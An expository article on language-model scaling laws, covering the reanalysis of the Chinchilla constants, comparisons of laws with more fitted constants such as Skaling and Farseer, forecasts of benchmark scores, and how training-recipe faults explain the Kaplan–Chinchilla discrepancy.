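Besiroglu and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to get an interval for a as narrow as the published one, which is 0.001 wide. Their standard error for a, from 240 runs, was 0.018, which gives an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, or fifty times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval fifty times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. (Without rounding the width up to 0.05, the answer is nearer 500,000.) The original team had between 400 and 500.

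They considered one innocent explanation for that many data points, which was that the fit had included intermediate losses. A training run records its loss hundreds of times, so such a fit would have had hundreds of thousands of points. They thought this unlikely, because Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that they had used only final losses. Hoffmann's team had also matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its planned length, so a loss recorded halfway through a long run isn't comparable with the final loss of a shorter one.

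A second group later checked the interval using a different figure, the plot behind Approach 2. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) built a program to extract data from vector graphics and applied it to this plot. The plot shows loss as a position on an axis, so they did not have to infer it from a colour. They recovered 115 runs, refitted the five-constant law and got a ≈ 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. This rules out the objection that imprecise reading of the first figure caused the wide interval. However, the 115 runs come from the same set of experiments as the first figure, so they add no new evidence about how networks scale.

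Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting the fit to each bootstrap sample from the finished fit to the full data, a common shortcut known as a warm start, instead of from scratch. This is compatible with the Chinchilla team's own explanation, which is that the optimiser stopped early. An optimiser that runs to the end will normally reach the new minimum from any nearby starting point, so a warm start does no harm. If the optimiser stops early, it barely leaves its starting point, so a hundred fits that start in the same place also end in nearly the same place. Their spread then measures how far the optimiser moved rather than how well the data determine the constants. The warm start is only a possible cause, because Sun and Xiao showed that it could produce the interval, not that the Chinchilla team had used it.

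### The effect on the recommended model

The quickest way to see what the error meant in practice is to spend the same compute budget with each set of constants. Gopher, the model that Chinchilla was meant to beat, used about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Putting that figure into the formula for the best split gives these recommendations:

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
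| Published, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The middle row matches the 40 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for Approach 3, which confirms that they used the unrounded constants in their own calculations. Besiroglu and colleagues put the original recommendation at about 70 tokens per parameter. The gap between 59 and 70 may come from a difference in scale, because the best ratio under the original constants rises with compute and reaches 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

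Under the refitted constants, the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters falls slightly as compute grows, from 18 at Gopher's budget to about 16 at 10^26 FLOP. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 were compatible with their fit for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 favoured smaller models than the other two approaches. They attributed this to the low-compute runs, which fitted the law less well, so the Huber loss treated them as outliers and gave more weight to the high-compute runs. They had also seen the best model size grow more slowly at high compute, so a fit dominated by those runs would recommend smaller models. They had a reasonable explanation and did not notice the early stop.

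The Chinchilla team's flagship model was close to the right size despite the error in the published constants. The team chose 70 billion parameters, the top of its 40 to 70 billion range, citing its dataset and computational efficiency. Approach 1 had put the best size at 67 billion, and the refit of Approach 3 puts it at 72 billion. The refitted exponent of 0.512 also agrees with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two approaches. The refit used the same formula, the same five constants and largely the same runs, but let the optimiser finish, so the error came from the unfinished optimisation and not from having too many constants.

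Training a smaller model would have raised the loss only slightly in any case. Under the refitted law, a 40-billion-parameter model trained at Gopher's budget would end only about 0.003 nats above the best possible loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that practitioners can still rely on the Chinchilla advice.

Forecasts of the loss suffered more. With the published constants and no rounding, a model would reach a loss of 1.8 at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 120 times Gopher's compute. The refitted floor is 1.817, so under the refit no model would ever reach 1.8. (The standard error of the floor is 0.03, so "ever" is too strong. But it would take far more compute than the original law suggested.)

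### What happened to later work

Hoffmann and colleagues have not revised their preprint of 29 March 2022, so it still contains the old constants. On the web page that accompanied the reanalysis, Besiroglu and colleagues listed work that had relied on these constants, including a study of the carbon footprint of training, the design of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama, a popular blog post arguing that developers might run out of text to train on, and several of Epoch AI's own studies. They wrote that many of these results might need revision.

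The best-known example concerns the compute used to run a model after training. Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle first presented the analysis in 2023, and a fuller version, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), appeared after the reanalysis. The paper minimises the total compute over a model's lifetime. Running the finished model takes 2N operations per token, a third of the training figure, so a developer who expects heavy use can save compute by training a smaller model on more tokens until it reaches the same loss. To match a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, with 10^13 tokens expected in use, Sardana and colleagues recommended 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, and calculated a saving of 28 per cent.

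Sardana and colleagues cite the reanalysis and mention the bias from rounding, but they kept the original constants for these calculations. With the refitted constants, the same example gives a model of about 11.6 billion parameters, trained on about 4.3 times the data, and a saving of about 43 per cent. The advice to train smaller models for longer still holds, and the saving is larger. This is because, under the refit, training a 30-billion-parameter model in the standard way takes only about a third as much compute as the original constants implied, so running the model makes up more of the lifetime total.

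That larger saving needs some caution, because the recommended model would have about 210 tokens per parameter and the Chinchilla runs rarely went above 100. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling across that whole range. But the law overestimated the benefit of further training when they fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. That fit put the floor E at 0.17, while the fit to all 47 runs put it at 1.45. Unlike the Chinchilla error, this one would remain even with a perfect optimiser, because the runs at ordinary ratios did not contain enough information to forecast the loss at much higher ones.

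The published constants mattered more for theories that try to explain the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues give two examples, by Michaud and colleagues and by Bordelon and colleagues, both published before the reanalysis. The original constants made the data exponent smaller than the model-size exponent (0.28 against 0.34), while the refit makes them nearly equal (0.37 against 0.35). A theory that set out to explain the gap would have been explaining an artefact of an optimiser that stopped too soon. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a newer theory, avoids the problem by fitting its own formula, in terms of network width, network depth and the amount of data, to the 245 reconstructed runs. It drops the ten runs with the fewest training tokens, on the grounds that those models had not yet trained long enough to follow a power law.

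## Do laws with more constants predict new scales worse?

Adding a constant to a scaling law cannot worsen its best fit to the training runs if the old law is a special case of the new one, because the new constant can take the value that gives the old law back. But people usually expect the forecasts to get worse, because a more flexible curve can follow the noise in those runs.

Adding constants to a scaling law usually raises the variance of its forecasts and lowers their bias, so the total error can rise or fall. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Variance is the part of the error that comes from noise in the runs used to fit the law, and it would change if someone trained those runs again. Bias is the part that would stay the same, because the formula has the wrong shape. In published tests, laws with six and eight constants have forecast larger runs better than the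 five-constant Chinchilla law, while one with nine constants did no better than one with three.

### When an extra constant pays for itself

Suppose a researcher has nine training runs, evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute over a 100-fold range, and each loss has a random error of 1 per cent. The researcher can fit a plain power law, which has two constants and is a straight line on logarithmic axes, or add a third constant that lets the line bend. The table gives the typical forecast error, in per cent, when the true trend bends gently, departing from the best straight line by at most 0.3 per cent over this range, and when it bends more strongly, departing by up to 0.9 per cent.

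| Scale of the forecast | Straight line, gentle bend | Straight line, stronger bend | Three constants, either bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in the ladder | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 times larger | 2.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 times larger | 4.4 | 13.8 | 8.0 |

When the bend is gentle, the straight line forecasts better than the law with a third constant, even at 100 times the compute of the largest run, although its shape is wrong. When the bend is stronger, the third constant cuts the error beyond the largest run by about 40 per cent.

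Distance doesn't change which of the two is better, because the bias of the line and the extra scatter of the curve grow by the same factor as the forecast moves outwards. The third constant lowers the expected error only if its true value is larger than its standard error. That standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but with the square of the ladder's width in log compute. Four times as many runs would halve it. Stretching the same nine runs over a 10,000-fold range would cut it to a quarter. (Real scaling laws aren't linear in their constants, so the rule is only approximate for them.)

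### The formulas

The table lists the main laws in order of size. N is model size, D is training tokens and C is compute, as before.

| Law | Formula | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D | 4 |
| Chinchilla | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |
| Skaling | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 |
| Broken Neural Scaling Law, one bend | a + bC^(−c₀) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) | 6 |
| Saturating law | E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ | 8 |
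| Farseer | exp(a₁N^a₂ + a₃) + exp(b₁N^b₂ + b₃) × D^(−exp(c₁N^c₂ + c₃)) | 9 |

In the Kaplan law, one constant, α_D, sets both how fast the loss falls with more data and how strongly model size and data interact. The Chinchilla law has no interaction, so an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the Skaling law, Videau and colleagues brought back Kaplan's outer exponent as a free constant, k, and kept Chinchilla's separate exponents inside the brackets. Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla law. If k is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one.

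Videau and colleagues looked for this interaction in the runs before choosing the formula. They fitted small quadratic surfaces to neighbouring runs and estimated how the benefit of a larger model changes as the data grows. Under any purely additive law, this benefit doesn't change. Their estimates of the change were non-zero across the whole grid, and most indicated that model size and data reinforce each other.

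Adding constants less carefully would have failed. The obvious extension of the Chinchilla law adds a product term, G/(N^μ D^ν), with three new constants. G has to be negative to match the observed interaction, but a negative term raises the predicted loss as the model grows. The term also shrinks more slowly than the main model-size term, so for a large enough model with little data, the extended law would predict that making the model bigger increases its loss.

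Houyi Li, Wenzhen Zheng and colleagues published the Farseer law in 2025, along with a public grid of 404 runs that is also called Farseer. For a given model size, the law is a floor plus a power law in tokens. The floor, the size of the data term and the data exponent all vary with model size, and each needs three constants.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, designed the saturating law for cases where data is scarce and a network sees the same examples many times. It separates the amount of unique training data, D, from the total seen including repeats, T. The three terms of h stand for undercapacity (the network is too small), undertraining (it has seen too little) and overfitting by the network (it is too large for its unique data, so it memorises). L₀ needs no fitting because it is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary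 size. When h is very large, the loss levels off at L₀, whereas the Chinchilla loss goes to infinity as the data shrinks. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla law when h is small, each example appears once and overfitting is negligible.

Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed Broken Neural Scaling Laws in 2023 for curves that bend. The curve falls with exponent c₀ well below the compute level d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further bend adds three constants.

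### Forecasts of the loss

The largest comparison of these laws used 112 runs from the Farseer grid. Videau and colleagues sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group. They fitted each law once to all the remaining runs. For comparison, they fitted a separate power law with a floor, L = AC^a + E, within each group. The table gives the average percentage error on the held-out runs.

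| Law | Constants | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All 112 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Separate power laws | 3 per group | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Skaling's overall error was 3.9 times lower than Chinchilla's, and also lower than that of the Farseer law, which has three more constants. The separate power laws did best at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the range that contains the usual compute-optimal ratios. Each has only three constants, though covering the whole grid takes 42. Because each one describes a single ratio, a developer can't use them to decide how to split compute between model size and data. They also beat the Chinchilla law in every range, although it was fitted to far more runs, as one would expect if the Chinchilla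 law's main problem on this grid is its functional form.

Videau and colleagues, who invented the Skaling law, also chose the test, and it did not extrapolate far. In each group, the held-out run with the least compute comes straight after the fitted run with the most, and no run in the grid used more than 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The Farseer team had set aside seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. On those seven, the average errors were nearly equal, at 2.46 per cent for Chinchilla, 2.43 for Farseer and 2.31 for Skaling. The pairwise fit that removes the floor, which had reduced Chinchilla's error to 0.79 per cent, reduced Skaling's only to 1.55. On the most distant public runs, the fitting method mattered more than the sixth constant.

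The result was very different on the team's own grid, where the three most distant runs used about 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute of any other run. Chinchilla's predictions for those three were off by 5.17 per cent on average, Farseer's by 3.98 per cent and Skaling's by 0.70 per cent. The gap is large, but it is based on only three runs.

The Farseer law's extra constants also make its forecasts vary more. Videau and colleagues refitted each law five times, leaving out different runs each time. On the seven distant runs, the standard deviation of the error was 0.19 percentage points for the Chinchilla law and 1.93 for the Farseer law. The average errors were almost equal, so a single fit of the Farseer law could have forecast much better or much worse than the Chinchilla law. Part of this variation may come from the optimiser, because Videau and colleagues found the Farseer law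 hard to fit with every method they tried.

An extra constant can also create a new flat direction in the fit. With k free, the estimated floor on the Farseer grid fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from this that the loss can fall almost to zero. A value of k below 1 makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, and a higher floor has much the same effect on the curve, so fitting runs that haven't begun to level off can't distinguish the two. When they fitted the law to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, k was 0.77, closer to the additive case, and the extra constant made little difference. The error on the largest model was 1.28 per cent with Skaling and 1.16 per cent with Chinchilla.

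Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test for OpenEuroLLM, a project developing open language models. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, they trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count, kept the best run, and held out the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the fit. The root-mean-square error on that model was 0.0174 for Chinchilla and 0.0056 for Skaling. They estimated k at 0.41, within the range of 0.31 to 0.45 that Videau and colleagues found on their two main grids.

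This is better evidence for the sixth constant than its inventors' tests, though the held-out model is only 1.7 times larger than the largest one in the fit. Ajroldi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such laws hold at much larger scales.

Skaling has more constants than Chinchilla, but its constants were better determined, contrary to the usual expectation. When both laws were refitted to 1,000 random resamples of the runs, the standard error of the floor was 0.25 for Chinchilla and 0.087 for Skaling, and that of the data exponent was 0.081 for Chinchilla and 0.022 for Skaling. The likely reason is that a law with the wrong shape fits different regions of the grid best with different constants, so its fitted constants depend heavily on which runs are in the sample. The standard errors then reflect some of the bias as well as the noise.

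### Where extra constants help and where tying them helps

Bryant and Liu compared a wider range of laws on four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language model runs. They held out the tenth of the runs with the most compute in one series of tests, and the runs with the most unique data in another. Their saturating law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. The table gives typical errors, in per cent, on the high-compute runs of two published sets.

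| Law | Constants | Hoffmann and colleagues' runs | Farseer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (power law in tokens with a ceiling) | 3 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Saturating law | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Broken Neural Scaling Law, two bends | 9 | 6.7 | 10.4 |

The two laws with nine constants are at opposite ends of the ranking on the Farseer runs. One of them, the broken law, did no better than M4, which has three. The broken law and M4 both describe the loss as a function of a single variable, so neither can represent the separate effects of model size and data. The broken law's six extra constants only add bends, which doesn't fix this.

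These results come from the law's inventors, but they applied the same rule for choosing test runs to all nine sets. The test runs were the top tenth of existing sets, so most forecasts were for scales close to the fitted ones. Bryant and Liu did not test Skaling, and Videau and colleagues did not test the saturating law, so there is no direct comparison of the two.

The saturating law's individual constants mean little when each token appears only once, because T and D are then the same number and the undertraining and overfitting terms both depend only on model size and that one token count. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the "overfitting" term became a second, slower power law in data, with an exponent of 0.18 compared with 1.30 for the other term, and it made up 64 per cent of h at the centre of the grid. The 95 per cent interval was 0.08 to 5.1 for the 0.18 exponent and 0.42 to 1.88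 for the floor. The forecasts were still good because the combination of terms was well determined where it mattered for those runs.

Bryant and Liu also tried simpler versions of their law. One replaced the overfitting term cN^γ/D^δ with c(N/D)^γ, which uses a single exponent for both model size and data and leaves the law with seven constants. In their own experiments, where networks saw the same data up to thousands of times, this raised the error on the fitted runs from 13 to 48 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 6 to 28 per cent on the image set CIFAR-100. Removing the overfitting term altogether raised the error even more.

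On the large published sets of language model runs, sharing the exponent left the in-sample error almost unchanged and improved the forecasts. Bryant and Liu attribute this to regularisation, which restricts a formula so that noise affects its fitted constants less. Where T and D are nearly the same across a ladder, the runs can't determine two exponents for the overfitting term, so setting them equal reduces variance and adds little bias. Kaplan and colleagues' tied exponents have the same effect, but they make the law less accurate if the data exponent and the interaction really are different.

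A law's prediction error can vary widely when there are few runs to fit. The set by Gadre and colleagues has 35 runs after filtering. Bryant and Liu held out four, leaving 31 to fit eight constants. The saturating law had the lowest median error, at 1.4 per cent against 3.7 for Chinchilla. But over 200 resamples its error ranged from 0.5 to 9.1 per cent, while Chinchilla's ranged from 1.3 to 6.0. Bryant and Liu advise against drawing conclusions from narrow margins on this set.

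### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Developers also want to forecast benchmark scores, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. As models scale up, these scores often follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. A law with a bend therefore seems like a natural choice.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared a Broken Neural Scaling Law with one bend and a plain power law. The power law describes the logarithm of the accuracy Q:

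−log Q = A/C^α

The power law has only two constants, but because it applies to the logarithm of accuracy, accuracy can still follow an S-shaped curve. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Using this law assumes that accuracy approaches 100 per cent with unlimited compute, so it has no constant like the floor E.

Researchers trained models with 20 tokens per parameter, fitted a power law and a broken law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and forecast scores on twelve popular benchmarks at up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the power law and 2.5 for the broken law, and each law was better on six benchmarks. The broken law did much better on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, with a relative error of 0.6 per cent against 3.5 per cent for the power law. On the easy version of ARC,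 a set of science questions, the power law's relative error was 2.4 per cent, much lower than the broken law's 7.0 per cent.

Results from the same study show the classic pattern of overfitting. The broken law had a lower error than the power law on the runs used for fitting (0.007 against 0.011), but a higher average error on the larger runs (2.7 against 2.0 per cent). Its error also varied about twice as much across benchmarks. When Krajewski and colleagues moved the compute cut-off between fitted and held-out runs, the power law's error generally stayed low, though the broken law did better in some cases.

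Krajewski and colleagues also tested a common two-stage method, which first forecasts the loss on the benchmark's correct answers and then converts it into accuracy with a second fitted curve. Its average error was 6.4 or 6.7 per cent, depending on the second curve. They attribute these errors to the second stage enlarging errors from the first.

Krajewski and colleagues' results are more encouraging than some earlier work. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. The two findings are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks and gave their models a fair chance of learning them, with code and mathematics making up a quarter of the training text. When they trained similar models on C4, a collection of general web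 text, scores on only eight benchmarks rose more than ten points above chance, and the models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics. They also excluded runs that scored within five points of chance from the power-law fits, because those scores were noisy.

So the two-constant law's success applies to tasks that models have already begun to learn. If every model in the ladder still scores near chance, the scores contain almost no information about where steep improvement begins, and adding constants to the law doesn't add any. Krajewski and colleagues note that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task.

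### How many runs a constant needs

Most studies fit their laws to far fewer runs than these comparisons did. In the survey by Li and colleagues, most of the papers that gave a count had fewer than 50 data points. Fifty runs give 25 per constant for a two-constant power law, ten for the five-constant Chinchilla law and between five and six for the nine-constant Farseer law. Videau and colleagues fitted their laws to 302 Farseer runs, so even the nine-constant law had more than 30 runs per constant. A flexible law can look safer on such a large grid than it would be with the number of runs most studies have.

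A wide spread of runs can make up for having few of them. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted at most 45 combinations of model size and token count, and the six-constant law still forecast the held-out model well. Their runs ranged from about six tokens per parameter to several thousand, so the interaction between size and data was easy to see.

Videau and colleagues tested the effect of spread by fitting the laws only to the low-compute edges of their grids, which are the smallest models at every token count and the shortest runs at every model size. This cut the total compute of the fitted Farseer runs about tenfold. On the seven distant Farseer runs, Chinchilla's error rose from 2.5 to 9.8 per cent, while Skaling's fell from 2.3 to 1.5. On their own grid, Chinchilla's rose from 5.2 to 14.6 per cent and Skaling's from 0.7 to 1.2. Runs along the edges show how the loss changes with size and with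 data, but a forecast for a large model with a lot of data also depends on how the two combine. An additive law like Chinchilla assumes a fixed form for that combination, and the assumption was wrong on these grids.

A ladder at a single ratio is at the other extreme. With equal exponents it can't separate A from B, as the earlier example with 20 tokens per parameter showed, and the Skaling law adds a second ambiguity. At that ratio it becomes

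L = E + (A + B/20^α)^k / N^(αk)

which is a floor plus one power of N. The runs can determine the floor, the amplitude and the product αk, but not α or k alone. Such a ladder supports three constants. A developer who will train the large model at that same ratio loses nothing by fitting the three-constant power law, the one that did best near the compute-optimal ratio on the Farseer runs.

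## When does the fault lie in the training runs and not in the fit?

A fitted law describes the runs it was fitted to, including anything unusual about how researchers trained them. Bryant and Liu write that the effects of the training recipe are "absorbed into the fitted constants". This does no harm if the recipe suits every model size equally well. But if it suits small models worse than large ones, the fitted trend includes that difference, and the forecast extends it to scales where it no longer exists.

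Suppose that the best achievable loss is 4x^−0.08, where x is compute in multiples of the smallest run, and that the largest run is at x = 100. Poor tuning leaves the smallest run 10 per cent above its best loss and a run at x = 10 about 5 per cent above, while the largest run reaches its best loss. The measured losses then lie on the power law 4.4x^−0.101. A fit matches them exactly, but its forecast at x = 30,000 is 11 per cent too low. A better fitting algorithm would find the same curve, more runs with the same training recipe would fall on it, and holding out the largest run would not reveal the problem.

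### Two recommendations for the same compute

Faults in the training runs explain most of the disagreement over how fast the best model size grows with training compute C. Kaplan and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.5. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) quotes the Kaplan team's conclusion that "big models may be more important than big data".

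*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and of several later models. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares GPT-3 with what the two rules give for that amount of compute.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
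|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Kaplan and colleagues | 520 billion | 100 billion | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Refitted Chinchilla law | 53 billion | 1 trillion | 19 |

OpenAI did not follow the rule to the letter, but GPT-3 was still more than three times larger than the refitted law recommends. Other developers went further in the same direction. Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, were larger still, and neither saw more than 300 billion tokens. Under the refitted law, GPT-3's split raised its loss by about 0.016 nats, and the best split would have reached the same loss with about 60 per cent of the compute. (That law describes a different text mixture and tokeniser, so the figures are only indicative.)

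### Tracing the disagreement

Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 result and then remove its causes one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. They began with the counting method, batch size and learning-rate schedule of Kaplan and colleagues. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

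| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | Best tokens per parameter, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style runs | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

A power law fitted to the Kaplan-style runs explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than the power law for the tuned runs did. The 95 per cent interval for the Kaplan-style exponent was only 0.82 to 0.85. Resampling measures the noise in a set of runs, but it can't reveal a fault that all the runs share.

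The first correction is to count the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both model size and compute. In Porian and colleagues' grid of models, leaving it out misses about 10 per cent of the compute for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

Pearce and Song derived the effect of this omission. If a network's width and depth grow together, the output layer grows in proportion to the width, and the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width. A model with N other parameters therefore has N + ωN^(1/3) in total, where ω is about 47,500 for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. The two parts are equal when each has about 10 million parameters. Far below that size, the total is nearly proportional to N^(1/3), so the Chinchilla term A/N^α behaves as if its exponent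 were α/3. The best model size for training compute C, counted without the output layer, then grows as C^(β/(α/3+β)). With the refitted constants, that exponent is 0.76, compared with 0.51 for large models.

They then simulated runs from the Chinchilla law over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, counted parameters as that study did, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they counted them as the 2020 study did.

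The next correction was to the warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Small models would ideally have trained for about that long or less, so they had to train for longer just to finish the warm-up. This inflated the best number of training tokens for small models, so that number seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size seemed to grow fast. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

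Batch size had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues processed about 524,000 tokens per update at every scale, so a small model whose best training length was 100 million tokens got only 191 updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each model size from a sweep over small models. Their scaling law, extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, predicted a best model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

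Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the learning rate decay, but it made little difference to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues did not match the decay to the length of each run. Their schedule stretched over 131 billion tokens, while the best runs at those budgets never exceeded 10 billion, so the learning rate hardly decayed. Adding a proper decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the tuned runs reached 0.50 without any decay. Pearce and Song also found that decay had little effect.

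Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger compute budgets. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the batch size and learning rate each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but by very little at the largest, which is why these changes tilted the fitted trend.

The two studies disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, while in the reproduction by Porian and colleagues it accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34. They disagree partly because they explain different figures. Kaplan and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for their large batches. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted figure, and Porian and colleagues explain both. When Porian and colleagues restored the old counting and the long warm-up to their tuned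 runs, they got 0.717. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, because their experiments used about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's tiny models and included the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not examine.

Porian and colleagues also found that two of the faults nearly cancelled out in the loss. The long warm-up and large batches raised the loss of the small runs, while leaving out the output layer undercounted their compute. As a result, the curve of best loss against compute was almost the same for the Kaplan-style runs as for the tuned ones. A set of training runs can therefore give the right loss for each amount of compute but the wrong split of that compute between model size and training data.

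### Tuning small models

Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning a ladder of model sizes needs, using their four small sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. They trained 826 to 934 versions at each size, with random values for seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), including the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to the best loss from 4, 16, 64 or 256 versions per size, and checked the forecasts on larger models, up to 268 million parameters.

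With four hyperparameter settings per model size, the scaling law was not visible. With 16 it was too noisy to estimate reliably. With 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Most researchers tune over a small grid, so they may well conclude that small models don't follow a scaling law when they just haven't found good enough settings.

Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If a researcher tries four random settings, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger. A margin of 0.1 bits is also loose, at about twenty times the error of the group's best forecast at 268 million parameters.

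Lourie and colleagues explain the change by counting the hyperparameters that matter. Near the best setting, the extra loss is roughly a sum of squares over γ independent directions, where γ is this effective number of hyperparameters. The settings with an extra loss below ε therefore fill a volume proportional to ε^(γ/2), so the best of M random settings typically has an extra loss proportional to M^(−2/γ). Running four times as many settings halves this extra loss if γ is 4 and cuts it sixteenfold if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell as models grew and reached about 1 in the largest. They don't know whether this would hold for other ways of setting up the network, such as schemes that adjust each layer's learning rate to its width.

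Small models also take little compute to train. If training tokens grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Porian and colleagues used more compute on their tuning sweep than on a scaling experiment with a fixed schedule (2.0 × 10^20 FLOP against 1.5 × 10^20). They say in hindsight that sweeping only models of up to 57 million parameters would have led to similar settings with about a fourteenth of the compute.

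Two studies seem to disagree about how much parameter counting and learning-rate decay matter, probably because they measured different things. Lourie and colleagues judged a law by its forecasts of the loss, and adding learning-rate decay cut the squared error of those forecasts by 98 per cent. They also counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time, as refitting the constants can make up for a different way of counting. In their work on the Kaplan discrepancy, Porian and colleagues found that the way parameters are counted mattered a great deal and decay very little. They looked at the best split between model size and tokens, which depends directly on what counts as size.

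### Changing one choice at a time

Li and colleagues studied how much each choice in a scaling study changes its advice. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to three sets of runs: the 245 reconstructed runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They started from a baseline and varied one choice at a time.

| Choice | What they compared | Effect on the recommended split |
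|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Best rate for each run, one fixed rate, or all rates together | Very large |
| Range of model sizes | All sizes, up to 400 million, or up to 100 million | Large when they dropped their own biggest models |
| Tokens per parameter | All ratios, at most 18, or at least 22 | Best ratio fell below 18 or rose above 22 to match |
| Counting of parameters | With or without the embedding layers | Large for the runs of Porian and colleagues, and growing with scale |
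| Counting of compute | With or without the embedding layers, or 6ND | Almost none |
| Checkpoints | Final loss only, or losses from partway through training as well | Often closer to Hoffmann and colleagues, but unreliable |

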